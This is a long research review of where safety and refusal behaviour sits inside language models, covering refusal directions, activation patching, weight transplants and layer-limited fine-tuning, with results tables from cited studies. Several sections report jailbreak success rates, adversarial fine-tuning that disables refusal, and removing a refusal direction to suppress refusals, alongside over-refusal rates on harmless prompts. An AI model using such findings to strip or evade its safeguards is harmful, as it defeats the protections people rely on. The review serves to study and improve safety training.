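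The wrapper idea fits well with the view that safety training is superficial, but it doesn't settle whether late-layer changes depend on earlier computation. Both arms of Zhou's experiment probably count as wrappers, since the base models could presumably already write JSON and XML, yet the two arms' interactions differ by several logits. A wrapper can also have an early part and a late part, and the late part may be useless without the early part.

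In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied safety training in an artificial language where every input combines an operation with some text to apply it to. Whether an input is unsafe depends on the combination, just as designing a bomb is unsafe but designing a bicycle or recounting the history of bombs is not. They trained a small transformer on the language, then trained it to follow instructions in that language. Finally, they fine-tuned this instruction-tuned model for safety, training it to respond to unsafe inputs with a special "null" token.

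They tried SFT, DPO and unlearning (which here also penalises the undesired response), and subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights afterwards:

ΔW = W_safety − W_instruction

Here W is the first matrix in a layer's feed-forward (MLP) block. The change to it, ΔW, was small and responded to the states of unsafe inputs but hardly at all to those of safe ones. Its output lay mostly in directions that the original matrix barely used, which gave unsafe inputs a component that the old weights couldn't have produced. Scaling ΔW beyond its trained size made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) without hurting its performance on safe inputs.

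To follow the separation through the layers, Jain and colleagues compared each input's activations a(x) with the average for unsafe inputs and the average for safe ones:

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_safe‖

A positive τ means the input lies closer to the safe average. Safe and unsafe inputs separated most clearly in the deeper layers, and more clearly after DPO or unlearning than after SFT. The chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B showed similar clusters, but they were compared with pretrained models, so the differences also include the other effects of post-training.

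The layer measurements are weak evidence for a late mechanism, because any separation that earlier layers create carries over into deeper ones. Jain and colleagues also focused their weight analysis on the last two blocks because the clusters were strongest there, so the earlier blocks are less well examined.

Their jailbreak results are more relevant to dependence. The most effective artificial jailbreak succeeded against one of the DPO models 97.2% of the time. Successful jailbreaks had activations close to those of safe inputs, and ΔW barely affected them. The late filter evidently works only when its input state looks unsafe. But this would be true whether the instruction-tuned model already produced such a state or safety training first had to make it more distinct. Running the safety-tuned final blocks on the instruction-tuned model's state would distinguish these possibilities.

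### Three ways of teaching refusal

In the artificial language, the three training methods looked like stronger and weaker versions of one mechanism. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared methods on full-size models and found that the mechanism itself differed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with ordinary SFT, with SFT on responses that first reason about whether a request is harmful, and with ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. They describe all three starting models as base models, but Qwen3-8B seems not to be one, because they also call it a reasoning model and turn its thinking mode on and off.

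Both SFT versions used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs a preferred and a rejected response to every prompt, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts. The two SFT versions can therefore be compared more directly with each other than with ORPO. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of adversarial harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset that succeeded, and the second is the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

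| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 / 6.0 | 47.8 / 59.6 | 45.3 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1 / 0.4 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 / 17.2 | 35.3 / 62.4 | 36.6 / 24.0 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO gave the best protection against these attacks on every model. Ordinary SFT left a third or more of the attacks working and made the models refuse many harmless requests.

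To compare the models' internals, Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each layer, the direction along which the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests differ. Every training method moved this direction away from the starting model's. On all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless requests was largest around layers 22 to 30 after SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning. The depth at which refusal seems to be located therefore depends partly on the training method.

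Patching states between harmful and harmless prompts had its largest effect in the late layers for every training method, but a late-layer patch also carries over whatever earlier layers added, so the results for individual components are more informative. In Llama, an attention head in layer 30 worked against refusal after all three kinds of training (−0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO). After SFT with reasoning, Llama relied heavily on the feed-forward block in layer 31 (+0.90), while after ORPO the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks. Qwen relied mainly on feed-forward blocks after every method.

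Adding the refusal direction to a model's hidden states prevented more attacks in the middle layers than in the layers with the strongest patching effects, which were mostly later. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the Gemma model trained with reasoning. Adding the direction in layers 22 to 26, where it was largest, cut successful attacks by 18.8 percentage points. Adding it in the five layers with the strongest patching effects cut them by only 5.8 points. For Qwen after SFT, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. This suggests that the late layers act on a signal already present in the middle of the network. But hidden states generally grow with depth, so an addition of the same size has less influence in later layers, and this could account for some of the gap.

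They argue that safety training should achieve three things: refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, safety gains that don't reduce general capability, and behaviour that small local edits can correct. No method achieved all three. When they strengthened the refusal direction in the SFT Llama model, its accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to zero. After ORPO, Gemma's refusal was spread over many components, but the model refused too many harmless requests, and steering a single attention head didn't fix this. Training with reasoning produced the most correctable models, but their replies were longer and more expensive.

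Nguyen and colleagues call this a trilemma, which seems too strong. They tested three methods on models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with a single training seed. In two runs of the same Gemma checkpoint, responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts also switched from refusal to compliance. The results show that these models lacked the combination, but another method might still achieve it.

These experiments also patch only within a single checkpoint, so none of them tests the post-trained late layers on the starting model's state. They do show that the training method changes how refusal works, which makes it plausible that the method also changes C.

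### Training only some of the layers

An experimenter can also decide in advance which layers are allowed to learn. Suppose safety training leaves every layer before the cut frozen. The early state is then the same before and after training, U_D = U_B, and so

Δ_D = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B) = Δ_B

Training only the late layers makes C zero by construction, whatever the model learns. Training only the early layers also makes C zero, because swapping unchanged late layers has no effect. The useful measurements are how well the model learns to refuse and how long the refusal lasts under further training. If training only the late layers worked as well as training all of them, the base model's early layers would already have to produce all the information needed for refusal. Even then, ordinary safety training might find a different solution that relies on changes to the early layers.

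*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) comes closest to this experiment. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used harmful questions paired with refusals to teach refusal to models already trained to reason. On a 48-layer model, they limited LoRA to one block of 16 layers at a time: early (layers 5–20), middle (17–32) or late (25–40). The middle block gave the best balance between safety and reasoning ability, and training it alone was often sufficient.

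LoRA matrices of rank 1, the smallest possible, were also enough to teach refusal. When all the weights were trained, the changes to most matrices had a much higher stable rank (roughly, the number of directions that matter), about 40 to 100. Much of the weight change from full safety training may therefore have little to do with refusal, which is another reason not to infer the location of a behaviour from the size of the update.

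Late layers may still be able to learn to refuse, even though the late block did worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman judged each block by safety and reasoning together, so a block could do worse because it damaged reasoning. The late block also left out the final eight layers. The starting models had already had some post-training, and their early states reflected it.

Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, found a similar advantage for the middle layers in general preference training. They applied DPO to 10,000 response pairs from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, limiting LoRA to one window of adjacent layers at a time and running three seeds per window. On Qwen2.5-7B, the loss on unseen pairs was lowest for layers 13–21 (0.6753), compared with 0.6919 for layers 0–8. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was lowest for layers 6–16 (0.6559) and above 0.681 for the two deepest windows.

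These small differences matter because a model's DPO loss before training is ln 2, or about 0.693. Qwen's earliest layers therefore learned almost nothing, and Llama's deepest windows reduced the loss less than a third as much as its best window did. Llama's best window ends before layer 19, where the late part begins in Zhou's test of the same base model, so the training that reduced the loss most left every late layer unchanged from pretraining. This fits the possibility that much of post-training's effect comes from changes earlier in the network.

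But a lower loss didn't reliably produce better answers. With the same number of trainable parameters, Chen and colleagues got a lower loss on Llama by training the middle third of the layers than by spreading the parameters over all layers, yet both language models they used for pairwise comparisons preferred the answers from the spread-out version. Chen and colleagues trained only the attention matrices, so the late feed-forward blocks, where Jain and colleagues found their filter, stayed fixed.

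Both layer-limited studies were designed to measure learning and its drawbacks, not how long the behaviour lasts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested durability in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, but they froze the lower layers during later harmful fine-tuning, not during safety training. They found that this could preserve refusal against small amounts of harmful data but not larger amounts.

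A more direct experiment would train three copies of one base model to refuse, updating only the early layers in the first, only the late layers in the second and all layers in the third. After matching their refusal rates, the researcher would give all three the same further training on harmless data. If refusal normally fades because further training undoes changes in the early layers, it should last longer in the late-only copy than in the fully trained one, because the late-only copy relies on an early state that pretraining built. If it fades just as quickly, the more likely causes are damage to the late weights or a shift in the early state away from the base model's.

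## Whether the base model already computes the signal that refusal uses

A portable safety change must use information already in the base model's state, most obviously a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers have looked for this signal mainly by finding a "refusal direction" in either the base or the fine-tuned model and testing it in the other. Two studies from 2024 suggested that base models already have this signal, but later comparisons found that post-training changes it a good deal.

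### Computing a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the hidden states at the tokens that the chat template places after each request. For every layer l and token position i, they then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

r(l, i) = mean state for harmful requests − mean state for harmless requests

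The result is a vector that points from one average to the other, and its length is the distance between them. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate vector. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that most affected refusal on a separate set of requests without otherwise changing the model's behaviour much.

If the direction controls refusal, adding the vector to the states of harmless requests should make the model refuse them, and removing the component along that direction should reduce refusals of harmful requests. They found both effects across 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

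The subtraction picks up everything that differs between the two sets of requests. A chat model recognises the harmful requests as harmful and also prepares to refuse them, so the resulting direction can mix recognition with refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that the two are partly separate. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, some features affected refusal for every kind of harm, while others were specific to one kind, such as fraud or violence. Suppressing the specific features lowered the activity of the general ones by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random features. Recognition of a particular harm seems to come first and to drive a more general refusal signal.

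A base model could detect harmfulness without using it to decide whether to refuse. The same subtraction in a base model would then give a direction for harmfulness that has little to do with refusing.

### Signs of refusal in base models

Arditi and colleagues also tested whether the direction exists before fine-tuning. They took the direction from a chat model, ran the corresponding base model on harmful and harmless requests, and measured the cosine between each hidden state and the direction. (The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) In all four base models, the cosine was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that safety fine-tuning repurposes an existing representation. They only measured the base model's states, so the test can't show whether the base model uses the direction.

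In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. Adding a refusal direction, taken from either the base model or the chat model, raised the base models' refusals of harmful requests to over 88%. In the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction almost eliminated refusals. Kissane and colleagues took this as evidence that chat training had reinforced a mechanism already present in these two models.

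In the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, however, removing the direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Adding the base model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't do the task. Removing the base model's direction from Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, didn't stop refusals either, but removing Vicuna's own direction did.

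One possible reason is the training data. LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT, while the pretraining data of the other two may contain chatbot refusals. Commenters on the post pointed out that the developers of such models also filter their pretraining text or add synthetic text and examples of instructions. Qwen's base model could follow the chat template, which suggests that it had seen a lot of conversational text. However, according to a reply in the same discussion, Pythia-12B, whose pretraining text is public, refused 13% of harmful requests with a simple prompt. Refusal rates evidently depend heavily on the prompt, since the same model refused all of the requests with Vicuna's system prompt, though many of those refusals were incompetent.

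Whether a base model learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts or from ordinary writing matters little for portability, because the signal would be available to safety fine-tuning in either case. But the source of the signal does affect which models the finding applies to. Recent base models were probably trained on far more chatbot text than LLaMA 1 was, so their earlier layers may compute more that the late layers can use.

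### Directions taken from the base model

Most of the 2024 experiments took a direction from the chat model and looked for it in the base model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, instead computed truthfulness and refusal directions in the base model and tested them in the models post-trained from it.

The truthfulness direction transferred almost perfectly from the base model to the Instruct model. Du and colleagues computed it from true and false statements, in prompts asking the model to label each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier built from the base model's states sorted the states of Meta's Instruct model about as accurately as the Instruct model's own classifier. The difference in accuracy ranged from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points across six sets of statements. They also used the direction to flip the Instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE".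 On a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift, the Instruct model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88 and the base model's scored 0.66 to 0.90.

Refusal was different in that the directions from the base and post-trained models had a very low cosine similarity, and the base direction worked poorly in most tests. Each figure below is the percentage of 100 requests for which the reply opened with a refusal phrase.

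| Model | Test | No change | Own direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | Removed, harmful requests | 21 | 17 | same as own |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | Added, harmless requests | 1 | 59 | same as own |
| Tulu SFT | Removed, harmful requests | 99 | 79 | 99 |
| Tulu SFT | Added, harmless requests | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Meta Instruct | Removed, harmful requests | 98 | 1 | 95 |
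| Meta Instruct | Added, harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 8 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction has limited transfer from base to post-trained models. This is clearly right for Meta Instruct, but when they added the base direction to the Tulu SFT model, it refused 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model itself. The later layers of Tulu SFT therefore apparently respond to the base model's signal at least as well as the base model's own later layers do. A portable late change would produce this pattern. Other explanations are possible, since the rest of the hidden state came from Tulu SFT, and the base model's 59% may be too low if it refused in words that a search for set phrases misses.

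Tulu SFT and Meta Instruct come from separate training programmes, so the gap between them isn't evidence that the later stages of training cause the loss of transfer. Zhou's interaction was also much smaller for Tulu SFT than for Meta Instruct. Two models are too few to show whether base directions transfer worse to descendants with a larger interaction, but this would be easy to check with more models.

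The vector's length could explain some of the failure in Meta Instruct. Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, so a short base vector might have had too little effect. Kissane and colleagues adjusted the strength. But length can't explain the result of the removal test, because removing a component depends only on the vector's direction. Meta Instruct still refused 95% of harmful requests without the base direction, so its refusals don't depend on that direction.

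The base model's own refusals barely depend on the base direction either, since removing it lowered them only from 21% to 17%. The procedure may have found a poor direction in a model that seldom refuses, in which case the direction's failure in Meta Instruct is weak evidence about what the base state contains. LLaMA 1 failed the same test, so Llama base models may not rely on a single direction for refusal. But Du and colleagues also report limited transfer in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the two models in which Kissane and colleagues found the clearest signs of a shared mechanism.

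*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the similarity more precisely in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers release checkpoints from throughout training. The cosine between the base direction and the instruction-tuned model's direction was 0.155. The 95th percentile for unrelated directions with a matched spread was 0.070, so the base model has a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the base direction settled into its final form but got no closer to the later refusal direction, with the cosine staying between 0.139 and 0.155.

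Noisy estimates probably don't explain the low cosine. When Reblitz-Richardson computed each direction from separate halves of the prompts, the reliability was 0.99 for both models. Nguyen and colleagues' directions also mostly kept a cosine above 0.9 under resampling, but the cosine fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some layers of Qwen3-8B.

Reblitz-Richardson contrasts the refusal direction with a set of directions for moral content, which OLMo-3 learned in pretraining. The paper compares a cosine of 0.155 for refusal with 0.999 for moral content, but the 0.999 is between checkpoints within pretraining. Across post-training, which is the fairer comparison, the cosine for moral content was 0.757. That is still far higher than 0.155, so post-training altered the refusal direction much more than the model's representation of moral content.

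In another test, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the hidden state between 42 pairs of matched requests. About three quarters of the input that affected OLMo-3's refusals lay outside the moral directions, and the part inside was little more than a single direction for harm. But refusal in Llama-3.1-8B used a broader range of moral content, so the signal that a portable change would need may differ between model families.

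### Why the two sets of findings can both be true

Arditi et al. tested whether the base model represents harmful and harmless requests differently along the chat model's direction. Du et al. and Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the base model's own direction points the same way as the chat model's. The two tests are related by simple algebra.

Let r_B be the base model's difference vector and r_D the post-trained model's, both from the same requests, layer and token position. In the base model, the average gap between harmful and harmless requests along the post-trained direction is

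gap = |r_B| × cos(r_B, r_D)

where |r_B| is the length of r_B. Any positive cosine produces a gap. Suppose that r_B has a length of 10 and the cosine is 0.155 (the length is invented). The gap is then 1.55. If individual requests vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the averages are about three standard deviations apart, and the post-trained direction separates the two groups well. But nearly all of the base model's own difference still lies along other directions.

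So the base model can express the chat model's direction even though its own direction is quite different. It is harder to explain why the expression would be similar in strength, as Arditi and colleagues report. The corresponding gap in the post-trained model is just |r_D|. For the two gaps to be equal at a cosine of 0.155, r_B would have to be about six and a half times as long as r_D, which seems unlikely. (Arditi and colleagues plotted cosines and not gaps, so the calculation applies only roughly to their results.)

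The studies used different models and token positions. Arditi and colleagues compared base and chat states at a newline directly after the request, leaving out the template tokens that normally follow. Reblitz-Richardson took the refusal direction at one of those template tokens, the last position before the answer. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features are most active on the closing template tokens and that their activation falls sharply without those tokens. The newline test may therefore have mostly measured the recognition of harm, which the base model shares, while the test at the later position may have mostly measured the decision to refuse, which post-training adds. Measuring both vectors' lengths and the cosine between them at both positions in one pair of models could check this.

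The steering results are also compatible, because they test opposite transfers and one can succeed while the other fails. Kissane and colleagues added a chat model's direction to a base model, and the base model's unmodified late layers turned it into a refusal. Those layers can therefore already produce refusals when their input contains a strong enough refusal signal, which fits the possibility that safety fine-tuning acts mainly on earlier layers. Du and colleagues tested whether post-trained layers respond to the base model's direction.

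Both directions cause refusals in a base model, but that also doesn't show that they share a mechanism. Two different directions can produce the same words, as the incompetent refusals in LLaMA 1 suggest.

Du and colleagues tested this more directly for factual knowledge by copying the hidden state at one layer and token position from one model into the other, using pairs of true and false statements. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. This suggests that post-trained layers can still use the base model's representation of a fact, although post-training has also created representations that the base layers can't use. The result might not extend to refusal, which may depend on states at many positions.

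### Features and circuits that post-training strengthens

A direction could also change because post-training combines existing features in new proportions. Yeo and colleagues tested how well existing sparse autoencoders, trained on base models, could rebuild the chat model's refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, which rose to 0.98 after further training of the autoencoders on chat data. In terms of squared length, the base model's features miss about 26% of the direction and the adapted features miss about 4%.

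This suggests that most of the refusal direction can be built from features the base model already has. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Gemma dictionary has 32 features for every dimension of the hidden state, so it might also reconstruct many arbitrary directions fairly well. The adapted autoencoders were also trained on different text, so part of their advantage may come from the text rather than from any change in the model. Most importantly, a dictionary can contain a feature that the base model rarely activates on harmful requests.

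The idea that fine-tuning strengthens an existing circuit predates most of these experiments. Prakash and colleagues argued for it in 2024, and Kissane and colleagues cite them for showing that activations can transfer between pretrained and fine-tuned models.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, a more recent paper, compares attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning roughly doubled the effect of the early heads that carry a user's stated opinion, but hardly changed the heads in layers 17 to 31 that retrieve the answer. The ten strongest retrieval heads had an average effect of 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 after tuning. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads were the same in both models, so instruction tuning mostly adjusted components that already had these roles in the base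 model.

The doubling is probably an overestimate. The ten opinion heads were picked because they were the strongest in the tuned model, which tends to favour heads that scored high there partly by chance. A line fitted through all the heads in layers 0 to 16 has a slope of 1.33, which implies an increase of about a third. The slope for the later heads is 1.01. The comparison also used a chat template for the tuned model but not for the base model.

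The result is still an example of post-training amplifying an early signal without changing later components. If refusal worked this way, the base model's state would contain the signal that refusal uses, but in a weaker form.

### Whether the signal is strong enough to use

The cosine between two directions does not depend on their lengths, and a classifier can scale up a weak signal by any amount. A trained model's late layers, however, have fixed weights. If post-training fitted those weights to a strong signal, the layers might not respond to the base model's weaker version, even if a classifier could detect it without error.

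Adding a vector to the hidden states doesn't settle whether the base model already computes the signal that refusal uses, because the experimenter chooses how much to add and often adds it at every token position. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) studied a model that accepted harmful requests after adversarial fine-tuning. The paper took the difference between the model's hidden states on accepted harmful requests and on harmless ones. Adding this difference to the states of new harmless requests still made the model refuse at high rates, even though the model answered the harmful requests whose states already contained it. A direction can therefore be present, and can cause refusals when an experimenter adds it, without causing refusals at its natural strength.

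The evidence on representations suggests that most current base models probably already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so safety fine-tuning probably doesn't have to build this distinction from nothing. The evidence doesn't show whether the changed late layers can use the distinction when it is only as strong as it is in the base model. Only a hybrid run, in which those layers receive the base model's unaltered state, can test this.

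## Locating safety behaviour by depth: activation patches, stitched models and transplanted weights

Researchers have already done hybrid runs for refusal, though to answer a different question. They moved hidden states or weights from one model into another to find the depth at which a learned behaviour sits. Their results test the premise that safety training makes its decisive changes in the late layers, and one set includes enough numbers to calculate the interaction C for refusal.

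### What a patch moves and what a transplant moves

Patching a hidden state and transplanting a weight matrix can locate safety behaviour in different layers of the same model. The state after layer 20 reflects the computation of all 20 layers, and a patch there transfers their combined result. Laubrock notes that patching every token position at one layer is the same intervention as stitching, which runs one model's layers up to that point and the other model's layers from there on. Transplanting weights can transfer much less, because a layer copied without the layers before it operates on the state its new model produces.

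Take a single layer, and let f be its computation in the base model and f′ its computation after post-training. Let h and h′ be the states that reach it in the two models. The layer then adds this much to the difference between the models:

f′(h′) − f(h) = [f′(h′) − f(h′)] + [f(h′) − f(h)]

The first bracket is the effect of the layer's changed weights. The second is the effect of the changed input under the old weights, and it can be large even in a layer that post-training never altered.

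Suppose that post-training changes only layer 3 of a ten-layer model, where it adds one unit of a refusal signal, and that each later layer amplifies the signal by 20%. The signal grows to about 3.6 units by layer 10, so a comparison of hidden states will show the biggest difference there. Patching activations will transfer the full effect from any layer between 3 and 10, but copying the weights of one layer at a time will transfer it only at layer 3.

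A patching curve is most informative at the depth where the effect first appears, because patches at later layers should work almost automatically. Weight transplants can miss changes that depend on each other. If fine-tuning changed layers 3 and 7 and each change works only with the other, copying either layer alone may have no effect, and both will look unimportant.

### A middle-layer peak in a small model

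Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, patched hidden states one layer at a time between Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version. The test material was 80 pairs of responses from a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the measure was

log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

Patching the Instruct model's state into the base model raised this difference most at layer 8 of 16 and had little effect at early and late layers. Chaudhury concludes that alignment sits in a narrow bottleneck in the middle of the network.

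The weak effect of the late patches is odd, because a patch at the last layer gives the base model a state that already contains nearly all of the Instruct model's computation. It should therefore reproduce nearly all of the Instruct model's preference. Perhaps the intact Instruct model hardly favours y⁺ more than the base model does, in which case the large effect at layer 8 would occur only in the hybrid and in neither original model. Or perhaps the patches covered only some token positions. Neither explanation would mean that the late layers contribute little.

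The supporting tests have problems too. Chaudhury used LASSO regression, which sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, to test whether the distance between the two models' states at each layer predicted the gain from patching. Only layer 8 kept a coefficient (−0.18). Response pairs with a larger distance at that layer tended to show a smaller gain, which is not what one would expect if the change there produced the preference.

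In another test, states recorded on preferred responses raised the measure, and states recorded on rejected responses lowered it. Chaudhury interprets this as a directed reward signal. But these states also carry information about the words of the responses they came from, which alone could make the base model favour those responses.

It is unclear which kind of training the experiment tested, because the methods section describes the Instruct model as supervised fine-tuned but a figure labels it DPO. The study used one pair of small models and a measure that mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, so it is weak evidence for a middle-layer location and almost no evidence about refusal.

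### Copying refusal by copying weights

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights and counted refusals. Their main pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, which is the same model after further safety training on about 15,000 examples. The starting model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it isn't strictly a base model. This is partly an advantage, because the two models differ mainly in safety training.

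They collected 100 harmful requests that RealSafe refused and the starting model answered, along with 100 harmless requests on which the two models disagreed in the same way. They then copied parts of RealSafe into the starting model, read every reply themselves and counted the explicit refusals.

| Weights copied from RealSafe | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
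|---|---|---|
| Five early layers | 8 | 0 |
| Five middle layers | 8 | 0 |
| Five last layers | 8 | 0 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All feed-forward (MLP) weights | 61 | 33 |

The last five layers restore no more refusals than the first five or the middle five, so these counts don't support the idea that refusal is located just before the output. But the second half of the network restores nearly twice as many as the first half, so late layers evidently matter as a large group, at least in this pair.

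In a second pair, built on Llama-3.1-8B, the late layers were much worse at restoring refusals. Zong and colleagues tested the safety-tuned model, saferlhf_ultra_sft, on 30 harmful requests from each of three benchmarks. Its last five layers restored none of the 90 refusals, its entire second half restored only two, and its first half restored 30.

The large gap between the MLP and attention weights needs some qualification. In these architectures, the MLP matrices hold several times as many parameters as the attention matrices, so copying them replaces more of the model. The attention weights also matter much more in the safety-trained model than the figure of 8 suggests. The hybrid with only RealSafe's MLP weights can also be seen as RealSafe with its attention weights reverted, and it refuses 61 requests, whereas RealSafe refused all 100. The same attention change therefore adds 8 refusals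 in the starting model and about 39 when the MLP weights are already RealSafe's.

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and copied one block at a time. They also ran a greedy search, which starts with the best single block and keeps adding whichever block helps most. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches across the two pairs and three benchmarks.

However, the margins were tiny. In four of the searches, layers 8–11 beat the next-best block by a single refusal. In the other two, they tied with other blocks, once with every block at zero refusals, and won on a secondary count of safe answers that weren't refusals. On the larger set of 100 requests, layers 8–11 restored 13 refusals and layers 20–23 restored 11. Because the replies were generated with random sampling, a difference of two could easily disappear in another run. The evidence supports a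 slight advantage for layers 8–11, but restoring most of the refusals requires weights from other layers.

The gains from adding blocks one after another suggest that the later MLP changes work better once the middle ones are in place. On the 100 requests, layers 16–19 restored at most 7 refusals alone, but added 16 when the model already had layers 8–11, raising the count from 13 to 29. Layers 24–27 restored 7 alone and added 10 when three other blocks were already in place. The search selects for large gains, though, so it exaggerates them somewhat. In the smaller RealSafe sets, the best two blocks together restored only one or two more refusals than the sum of their separate effects.

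Adding a block sometimes reduced refusals. In RealSafe, the seventh and last block lowered refusals from 24 to 19 on 30 requests from the TwinPrompt benchmark. In the Llama pair, the seventh of eight blocks lowered them from 8 to 4 on the SGXSTest benchmark. On the set of 100, the last block lowered them only from 64 to 61, which could be chance. Zong and colleagues are right that the blocks' effects don't simply add up, but the evidence that particular blocks do harm is weak.

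### The interaction for refusal

Zong and colleagues don't calculate an interaction between early and late layers, but their counts for the two halves of the network can fill the four cells of Zhou's test, with the cut at half of the depth. Two cells follow from how they chose the requests: the starting model refuses 0 of the 100 and RealSafe refuses all of them. The first-half transplant gives RealSafe's early layers followed by the starting model's late layers, which refuse 24. The second-half transplant gives the reverse, which refuses 44. So:

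Δ_B = 44 − 0 = 44

Δ_D = 100 − 24 = 76

C = 76 − 44 = 32

RealSafe's late half adds 44 refusals when it runs on the output of the starting model's early layers, and 76 when it runs on the output of RealSafe's own. The late change keeps about 58% of its effect without the altered early layers, so it depends only partly on them.

Because each outcome is a yes or a no, C can also be counted request by request. A request adds 1 to C if neither half can refuse it alone, adds nothing if exactly one half can, and subtracts 1 if each half can. A total of 32 therefore means that at least 32 of the 100 refusals need both halves. The number could be as high as 56, depending on how many requests both hybrids refuse.

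The smaller sets allow the same calculation for both pairs of models. Each contains 30 harmful requests.

| Model pair and benchmark | Early half alone | Late half alone (Δ_B) | Late half on the aligned state (Δ_D) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt | 8 | 9 | 22 | 13 |
| RealSafe, SGXSTest | 11 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| RealSafe, AdvBench | 10 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Llama pair, TwinPrompt | 18 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
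| Llama pair, SGXSTest | 2 | 2 | 28 | 26 |
| Llama pair, AdvBench | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

C is positive in every row. In the RealSafe pair, the late half keeps 62% of its effect across the three benchmarks combined, close to the figure from the larger set. On AdvBench, a set of direct harmful instructions, it keeps 90%, and C, at 2 in 30, is too small to distinguish from zero. This might be because a blatantly harmful request already produces a clear signal in the starting model, but the counts alone aren't enough to confirm this.

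In the Llama pair, the late half restores 2 refusals when run on the starting model's state and accounts for 60 when run on the aligned model's state, so by this measure the late change depends almost entirely on the state it receives. The early half restores 18 of 30 refusals on TwinPrompt without the aligned late layers. The starting model's late layers can evidently turn an altered early state into a refusal, which is the third possibility raised at the outset.

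These are probably the most direct figures available on whether late-layer safety changes depend on altered early computation, but they are rough for several reasons.

The values of 0 and 100 result from how the requests were selected, so they are bound to be more extreme than those from a fresh test. Both models sampled their replies at random, so RealSafe might answer a request on a second run that it refused on the first. If RealSafe refused only 90 on a second run and the starting model refused 5, C would be 90 + 5 − 24 − 44 = 27. For C to fall to zero, the two intact models' refusals would have to total 68. That seems unlikely for a model with this much safety training, so C is probably positive, but its size is less certain. Chance variation between sets of 100 requests adds about 13 points of uncertainty either way, if the two hybrids' results are unrelated.

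Selection may also bias C upwards in another way. Zong and colleagues left out every request that the starting model already refused, and these probably included the ones on which its state contains the strongest signal of harm. The late layers might have handled those well without any change to the early ones.

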